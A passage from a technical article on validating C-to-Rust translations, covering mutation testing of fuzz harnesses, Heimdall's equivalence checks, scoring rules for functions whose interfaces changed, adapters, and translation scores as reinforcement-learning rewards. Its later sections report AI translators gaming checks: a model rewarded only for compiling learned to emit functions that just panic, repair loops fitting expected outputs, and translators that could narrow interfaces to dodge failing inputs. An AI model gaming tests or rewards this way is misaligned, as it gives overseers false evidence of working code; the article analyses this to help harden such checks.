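| PtrTrans | One quadtree library | 91% |
| FLOURINE | Functions with integer arguments | 88% |
| VERT | Functions with integer arguments | At least 78% |
| AdaTrans | Solutions to programming problems | At least 75% |
| SACTOR | Translations with a C interface | At most 63% |
| VERT | Functions with array or floating-point arguments | At least 60% |
| His2Trans | Libraries, one function at a time | 53% |
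| ACTOR | Programs and libraries | At least 42% |
| C2SaferRust | Four Unix utilities | 20% |

Some rates are minimums because mutants that made the program hang didn't count as caught. SACTOR's rate is a maximum because its records don't separate timeouts and differences in error messages from real catches. The harnesses did best on small functions with simple arguments and worst on the Unix utilities, even though Hassnain ran those on 8,574 cases.

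A surviving mutant can have several causes, and each needs a different response:

- The inputs never ran the changed code. The owner should add inputs that reach it.
- The code ran, but no input made the change matter. Changing `<` to `<=`, for instance, often matters only when the two values are equal, so the owner should add that case.
- The output changed, but the harness didn't compare that part of it. The owner should fix the comparison.
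- The change can't affect the output. In a loop that counts up from 0 to a positive `n`, replacing `i < n` with `i != n` changes nothing. Testers call such a mutant equivalent, and no harness can catch it.

The C2SaferRust mutants show how much unreached code can matter. Of the 1,892 bugs Hassnain planted, 935 survived and weren't identified as equivalent to the original code. The inputs never executed the code containing 619 of these. They did execute the other 316, so even full coverage with the same kind of inputs might have left about a third of the 935 uncaught. The 20% catch rate counts equivalent mutants in the total, and excluding those Hassnain identified would raise it to roughly 29%.

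Code that no test reaches is especially risky when the same tests guide the translation. *C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) divides the unsafe Rust that C2Rust produces into slices. A language model rewrites each slice, and the system then runs end-to-end tests. If no test reaches a slice, the tests can't detect changes in its behaviour, and a rewrite only has to compile to be accepted.

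### How Heimdall tested its check

Of the 34 translation systems that Hassnain surveyed, only one reports testing its check on translations known to be wrong. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translates eBPF programs from C to Rust. These are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. The C and Rust versions compile to the same kind of bytecode. Heimdall turns each version into logical formulas and uses the solver Z3 to check whether any input could make their outputs differ. For 109 of 115 programs, it found the whole translation equivalent.

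A mistake in Heimdall's own code could make a wrong translation look equivalent, so Dasu and colleagues tested it in three ways:

1. They ran 43 eBPF instructions on 200 random inputs each and compared Heimdall's results with those of a separate interpreter. All the instructions agreed, and the comparison also turned up a bug in the interpreter.
2. They ran ten network programs on 200 generated packets each and compared Heimdall's results with the Linux kernel's. These agreed too, both when the programs' data tables were empty and when they already had entries.
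3. They tested the comparison itself. In 359 checks of a program against itself, Heimdall never reported a difference. It flagged every pair in a set of deliberately different programs. They then made mutants by changing one field of the bytecode, kept the 119 that the interpreter confirmed to behave differently, and found that Heimdall caught all 119.

Checking a program against itself is as important as testing the mutants, because a broken checker that always reported a difference would also catch all 119 mutants. Running the C library on both sides of a fuzz harness serves the same purpose. Using an interpreter to confirm that each change alters the program's behavior is also worth copying, because it removes equivalent mutants before anyone has to examine them.

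The perfect score covers only the kinds of bugs that Dasu and colleagues planted. By default, Heimdall assumes that every call to a kernel helper function succeeds, so it can't detect a translation that mishandles a failed call. Its formulas also don't distinguish an atomic update, which is safe when several processors write at once, from an ordinary one. Dasu and colleagues added a separate count of atomic instructions to address this. Their mutants probably wouldn't have revealed the gap. An interpreter that runs one program at a time gives the same result for both kinds of update, so a mutant that replaced one with the other would have looked harmless.

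Another experiment used 16 C programs with one planted bug each and 18 correct programs. Heimdall reported 13 of the bugs and verified all 18 correct programs. In the three cases it missed, the Rust gave the same visible output as the faulty C. For a team that only wants the Rust to match the C, those three verdicts are correct. A bug planted to test a differential harness therefore has to go in either the C or the Rust, not both.

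### Mutants that imitate API drift

Changing an operator or a constant imitates an ordinary programming slip. It doesn't test whether the harness would notice a changed interface or a refused input. The harness owner can plant those mistakes directly, and doesn't need to wait for the Rust. The `kv_parse` harness loads two library files, so the owner can put a modified copy of the C library in place of the translation:

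```c
int kv_parse(const char *buf, size_t len, struct kv *out) {
#if MUTANT == 1        /* reject empty input */
    if (len == 0) return -1;
#elif MUTANT == 2      /* truncate an integer */
    len = (uint16_t)len;
#elif MUTANT == 3      /* ignore the length: stop at a zero byte */
    len = strnlen(buf, len);
#elif MUTANT == 4      /* return an error for one byte value */
    if (len > 0 && memchr(buf, 0xFF, len)) return -1;
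#endif
    return original_kv_parse(buf, len, out);
}
```

The owner builds the library once for each mutant and fuzzes it for as long as a normal run. Each of these mutants has a known exposing input, so a good harness should catch all four:

| Mutant | Exposing input | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject empty input | The empty buffer | A generator with a minimum length |
| Truncate an integer | A buffer of at least 65,536 bytes | A limit on input size |
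| Ignore a length | A zero byte before the end of the buffer | A harness that generates C strings |
| Return an error for one byte value | A buffer containing 0xFF | A harness that generates text, or skips inputs on which either side fails |

The truncated integer is the most likely to go undetected. Without a starting corpus, libFuzzer normally generates inputs of up to 4,096 bytes, which are too short to expose a length cut to 16 bits. The owner can raise the limit or add a few large inputs by hand.

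Other libraries need different mutants. For libcsv, the modified copy could pass its callback an empty string instead of NULL, or skip the last callback. For a function like `buffer_append_n`, it could append the whole string regardless of the length the caller gives.

Once the Rust translation exists, the owner should plant the same mistakes in it too, because a modified C library doesn't go through the adapter. An adapter that discards invalid UTF-8 would hide the fourth mutant, even if the harness had caught it in the C library.

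For ordinary mutants, the re-test's results vary too much to base a sensible pass mark on. Reading the surviving mutants and fixing the harness where they point to a gap is more useful. For drift mutants, the requirement can be that the harness catches every one.

### Unreachable code, cost and tests written for the score

Some code often can't run in the test, which is the usual objection to a coverage floor. A C library may contain code for other operating systems, or checks for conditions that its own callers never create. The Rust may have error branches that a correct translation never takes, so 100% isn't a sensible target for either language. Requiring written reasons for uncovered code works better than lowering the floor, because a lower floor also allows the fuzzer to miss code it could have reached.

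The reasons can be wrong, however, especially if a language model writes them. To test a claim that a region is unreachable, the owner can put an `abort()` there and run the fuzzer overnight. A crash at the `abort()` disproves the claim, but a run without one doesn't prove it. Some regions are also easier to reach than they look. For example, a test version of `malloc` that fails on a chosen call will trigger the out-of-memory code, including the path on which `kv_parse` returns −1.

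High coverage can take a lot of test code and money. Crustify added about 165,000 lines of Rust for libgit2, about 148,000 of them tests, and the whole campaign cost $2,308 in model use. A fuzz harness needs much less code, because one harness can run any number of inputs. The C tests that Arvinte and Cornelius had an agent write typically cost only a few dollars per library. Mutation testing mostly takes machine time. If building a mutant and replaying the corpus takes 30 seconds, 200 mutants take 100 minutes, while ten drift mutants take five minutes and are a good place to start for a team with little time.

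A more serious concern is that people and agents write poor tests when coverage is the goal. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the agent seeking line coverage missed many bugs that the agent looking for differences found. Crustify had a similar result. Without the tests that its reviewing agents added, its tests covered about 97% of the Rust lines for libgit2 and 98% for ffmpeg, but those agents still found ten places where the Rust behaved differently from the C.

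A differential harness is less vulnerable to this than a set of handwritten tests. An input added only to reach a new branch still goes through the same comparison as every other input, so it can expose a bug. The fuzzer should keep running after the harness has met the coverage floor.

Someone can also tune a harness to a fixed set of mutants. If the fourth mutant always rejects 0xFF, they can add one input containing that byte and leave the other invalid bytes untested. The owner can prevent this by choosing a different byte for each run.

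## Scoring functions whose interface changed

Even with a contract and a harness built from the C header, a translation can contain functions that the harness can't call. The harness owner can leave those functions out of the score, count them as failures, or write adapters so the harness can test them.

Suppose a library has 40 functions. The translator kept the interface of 30 of them, and 27 of those pass. It changed the interface of the other 10.

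| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the changed functions | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Count them as failures | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Write adapters, and 7 of the 10 pass | 34 of 40 | 85% |

If *q* is the share of the 10 changed functions that would pass, the true pass rate is (27 + 10*q*) / 40, which lies between 67.5% and 92.5%. It equals 90% only if the changed functions pass at the same rate as the others. They probably pass less often, because a function that needs new types usually handles buffers, callbacks or nullable pointers, which are harder to translate than integers.

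Excluding functions whose interface changed also rewards the translator for changing the interfaces of functions that fail. If it changes the interfaces of the three failing functions too, the score becomes 27 of 27, or 100%, although no function has improved.

A count of functions can mislead even when no functions are excluded. Of the 286 FLOURINE files that Hassnain tested, 185 were accessors for structure fields. A library with many such functions could score 90% with its main parser untested. The report should name the functions that the harness couldn't call and give all three counts (27 passed, 3 failed, 10 not compared) next to any percentage.

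### The case against automatic failure

Counting every changed function as a failure removes the incentive to change interfaces. It is also the right result when the contract requires the C ABI, because existing programs can't use the changed function. In Wang and colleagues' exercises, a translation that preserves every byte but breaks the required Rust interface counts as a failure. This is fair because the Challenger agent set the interface before the translator started.

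Without such an agreement, automatic failure can penalise good code. Eniser and colleagues describe a Go structure with fields that include slices of integers. The Rust version can hold each slice as an owned `Vec<i64>` or a borrowed slice. Both can be correct, and their harness converts either. A harness that supported only one would reject correct translations that used the other. Automatic failure also gives the translator a reason to keep raw pointers and the associated unsafe code that the project was supposed to remove.

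A translation may also fail because of a limitation in the harness. Eniser and colleagues count a translation as failed if their fuzzer can't convert its types to and from JSON. This caused 52.6% of their failures, while 40.3% had a real counterexample and 7.0% didn't compile. The average success rate across their five models was about 37%, so roughly a third of all attempts failed only because of the conversion. Excluding those attempts would raise the success rate to 55%, and if all of them were correct, it would be 70%.

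Eniser and colleagues acknowledge that they probably under-report success. They found truly incompatible signatures to be rare, so the tool presumably rejected many types that had a valid conversion it didn't support. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and most of the samples were Go, so the gap between the percentages matters more than the percentages themselves.

Bai and Palit show a similar gap on a C library, the audio codec libopenaptx. FLOURINE's public release doesn't include the code that extracts functions from a project, so they used the 31 of the library's 42 functions that it does include, with type descriptions and translations by GPT-4o. All 31 translations compile, but only 10 passed FLOURINE's fuzzing stage. Bai and Palit attribute the low pass rate to crashes in the fuzzer. RustAssure's symbolic check found 25 of the same 31 translations equivalent to the C code. The pass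 rate for the same Rust code was therefore 32% with FLOURINE and 81% with RustAssure, and at least 15 functions passed only the symbolic check.

The 81% isn't a proven success rate either. RustAssure represents each symbolic output as a graph and counts two functions as equivalent if their graphs match exactly. Bai and Palit chose this because it was simpler to build than a solver-based check, which could establish strict equivalence. RustAssure also gives every slice argument a length of 100, so it doesn't test how a function behaves at other lengths. Bai and Palit don't break down the 21 functions that didn't pass fuzzing, so some of them may have real defects.

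Bai and Palit's other experiment, described earlier, used only defective functions, so the 19 that FLOURINE's fuzzer failed to finish on were all defective. A harness's inability to run a function is therefore poor evidence of whether the function is defective, and somebody has to write an adapter to find out.

### Approving a change

A change that nobody has approved should count as a failure, so that the translator gains nothing by making it quietly. For a change with a good reason, the team can use the following procedure:

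1. The translator proposes the change. The proposal gives the old and new signatures, the reason, and anything a C caller can see that the new type can't hold. "Safe Rust can't read through this pointer" is a good reason. "The harness reports a difference on input 412" is a reason to fix the function.
2. The reviewer applies the information-loss test and decides before anyone has a score for the new version. If the team accepts a loss, the reviewer adds it to the contract as an exception.
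3. The harness owner writes the adapter or reviews one that the translator has drafted. Until the adapter is ready, the function counts as not compared.
4. The owner tests the adapter on a forwarding version of the new interface, in which each Rust function simply calls the C library, as described earlier.
5. The owner runs the translation on all the saved inputs and on the held-out inputs. An input that the harness used to compare must still get a comparison.

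The held-out inputs matter because a translator may have drafted both the new interface and the adapter while looking at the saved inputs. Hassnain's re-test included some systems that had recorded which inputs their checks ran. Of the 109 defects in translations those systems had accepted, 105 appeared only on inputs the checks never ran.

### What an adapter may do

An adapter may change how a value is represented, but it must not correct the value or decide which inputs to compare. The defective `buffer_append_n` from *His2Trans* shows how small the difference can be. The function takes a slice and a length limit, and ignores the limit. An adapter could call it in either of these ways:

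```rust
// Converts: the whole string and the limit reach the translation.
buffer_append_n(&mut b, data, len);

// Repairs: the adapter applies the limit that the translation ignores.
buffer_append_n(&mut b, &data[..len.min(data.len())], len);
```

If the test is to append one byte of `hello`, the first call appends all five and the comparison fails. The second call passes only `h`, so the defective function appends the right text and the comparison passes.

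The second call would be fine if the reviewer had approved an interface that takes only a slice, because every Rust caller would then have to cut the string before the call, as the adapter does. When it is unclear whether a line in the adapter converts or repairs, the owner can ask whether a user of the released library would have to write the same line.

| What the adapter does | Allowed? |
|---|---|
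| Builds a slice from a pointer and a length | Yes |
| Turns `None` into NULL | Yes |
| Turns each Rust error into its agreed C error code | Yes |
| Replaces invalid UTF-8 before the call | No, because this changes the input |
| Skips an input that the Rust type can't hold | No, because the harness must report the refusal |
| Catches a panic and returns −1 | Only if the released library does the same |
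| Sorts the Rust result | Only under an approved exception, with the C result sorted too |

RustMap broke the same rule on the output side when it checked bzip2, because it ran a recovery tool on the compressed file before decompressing it.

The owner should be most careful about changing an adapter after a test has failed. If a conversion bug in the adapter caused the failure, the forwarding version from step 4 will fail on the same input. If the forwarding version passes, the fault is in the translation and the adapter should stay as it is.

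### Releasing the code that passed

A score applies only to the exact code that the harness ran. FLOURINE's release broke this rule by including the 20 rejected files mentioned earlier, 7% of the 286 that Hassnain tested. Each is the first candidate from its experiment and is logged as not equivalent to the original. In each case a later candidate passed but wasn't released, so the published success rates may be right even though these files are wrong.

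One of the six defective files should pack four bytes into a 32-bit number by shifting the second byte left by 8 bits, the third by 16 and the fourth by 24. The Rust shifts each byte while it is still an 8-bit value, so the shifts do nothing and the function adds the bytes together. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C returns 775,475,992 and the Rust returns 337. FLOURINE's fuzzer had caught this bug, but anyone who downloaded the file as a success would still get it.

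A logged pass isn't enough either. Every defective rewrite that Hassnain found in C2SaferRust's Unix utilities was logged as passing. But when Hassnain reran the 27 tests that the system's loop had selected, the released code failed two, one because of the defect in `tail`. The owner should therefore run the final check on the release files.

Adapters make this harder because the harness tests the Rust code and the adapter together. If C programs will use the library, the adapter should be the released C wrapper, so that users get the conversion the harness tested. If only Rust programs will use it, the team can leave the adapter out of the release but should keep it with the test records.

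### The score as a training reward

A team can also use the score to train the translator by reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to the same task, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. A flaw in the score can then do more than mislead a reader once, because training can make the model repeat whatever answers the flaw rewards.

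Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, train small models in this way. Half of the reward comes from a second model that rates the translator's reasoning. The other half, the execution reward, comes from running the Rust:

- If the Rust doesn't compile, the reward is −1.
- If it compiles but passes no test, the reward is also −1.
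- Otherwise, the reward is the pass rate, *n*_pass / *n*_total.

Each C function has five tests. A language model writes the inputs, and the original C code produces the expected outputs. The only possible rewards are therefore −1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The model in training can't change the tests, and every candidate is run on the same five.

With only five random test inputs, a bug that affects one input in 20 has a 77% chance of going undetected, and the wrong translation would then earn the full reward. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss corner cases. They trained on programming and mathematics problems, so their results don't show what happens when a model can choose a library's interface.

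The formula's value depends heavily on who decides what goes into *n*_total. Suppose two of five inputs for `kv_parse` contain the byte 0xFF, and a model writes eight translations. Seven take bytes but return the wrong pairs for those two inputs, so each scores 0.6. The eighth takes a `&str` and can't receive the two inputs. If the harness owner has fixed the test set, those inputs count as failures and the eighth translation also scores 0.6.

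But suppose the harness drops inputs that the adapter can't convert. The eighth translation now passes three tests out of three and earns 1. Luo and colleagues use a training method that compares each reward with the average for its group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

If the reasoning half of the reward is the same for all eight versions, the advantage *A* is roughly 2.5 for the `&str` version and −0.4 for each of the others. Training would then make `&str` more likely, even though that version handles no more inputs correctly than the others. To prevent this, the harness owner has to keep *n*_total constant and count each refusal as a failed test.

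### Evidence that optimisation causes drift

The clearest evidence that a C-to-Rust model can exploit a weak reward comes from Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*. Their reward has two parts. The compilation part is 1 / (1 + *N*_err), where *N*_err is the number of compiler errors, so code without errors earns 1. The alignment part is the pass rate on unit tests. Where running tests wasn't feasible, it is the similarity to an existing Rust version of the same function. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters using four different weightings, and tested the results on 145 functions from two real projects:

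| Weight of compilation to alignment | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| 0 to 1 | 58.6% | 39.8% |
| 1 to 1 | 60.7% | 43.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 60.8% | 40.8% |

When rewarded only for code that compiled, the model learned to write trivial functions, such as ones that only call `panic!`, which nearly always compile but never do the required task. The other reward weightings used the same model, so the difference must come mainly from the reward.

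A function that always panics is, in a sense, the extreme case of input narrowing, because it rejects every input. But Feng and colleagues describe this as a failure to implement the logic, and they don't report whether the model also changed signatures. The reward in that run used no tests, and any harness that called the functions would have caught the problem. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit a bad reward, but not that a model trained against a differential harness would change the interface to avoid failures.

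The similarity score could also affect interfaces because it favours Rust that resembles an existing Rust version. If the people who wrote that version changed the C interface, a model could score higher by copying their changes than by keeping the C interface. Feng and colleagues don't test for this.

Some repair loops also seem to have made translations fit the check at the expense of matching the C. Three of AdaTrans's defective translations produce the expected outputs used in its loop, while the C produces different ones. This suggests that the loop influenced them, but the tasks resemble problems on the programming site LeetCode, so the model may already have known the standard solutions. The agents in *Building to the Test* put features where the tests would find them instead of in the library, but that experiment involved neither C nor Rust.

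Hassnain's re-test shows that checks miss defects, but it doesn't show what caused them. The rejected FLOURINE files were first candidates, so the model made the mistakes in them before it received any feedback from the fuzzer. This suggests that repair pressure did not cause those mistakes.

None of these studies provides direct evidence that training or repair makes interface drift more common, because none counts interface changes or refused inputs before and after optimisation and compares the result with a suitable control. A wider search might find a study that does.

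The worry is still reasonable, because a repair loop can increase the number of hidden defects without the model learning anything. In Eniser and colleagues' study, the most effective response to a failure was to discard the translation and request a new one with the original prompt, which worked better than showing the model the failing inputs. Much of the benefit of such a loop comes from trying again and keeping the first version that passes.

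Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, a 5% chance of being wrong with an interface that hides the error, and a 75% chance of failing the check. After one attempt, 5% of functions have a hidden error. After up to five attempts, the loop has accepted translations for 76% of functions, and about 15% of all functions have a hidden error. One in five accepted translations is wrong in both cases, but the number of wrong translations triples. On a difficult function, where a correct attempt is much less likely, most accepted translations could be wrong.

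A fairly simple experiment could test whether the check causes translations to narrow the inputs they accept or whether the narrowing comes from ordinary mistakes. Researchers would give the same model the same C functions and run two repair loops from the same first drafts. One harness would discard inputs that the Rust code rejects, and the other would report them as failures. After each round, the researchers would record every signature and count the rejected inputs on a held-out set. If narrowing became more common only with the harness that discards inputs, the check would be causing it.
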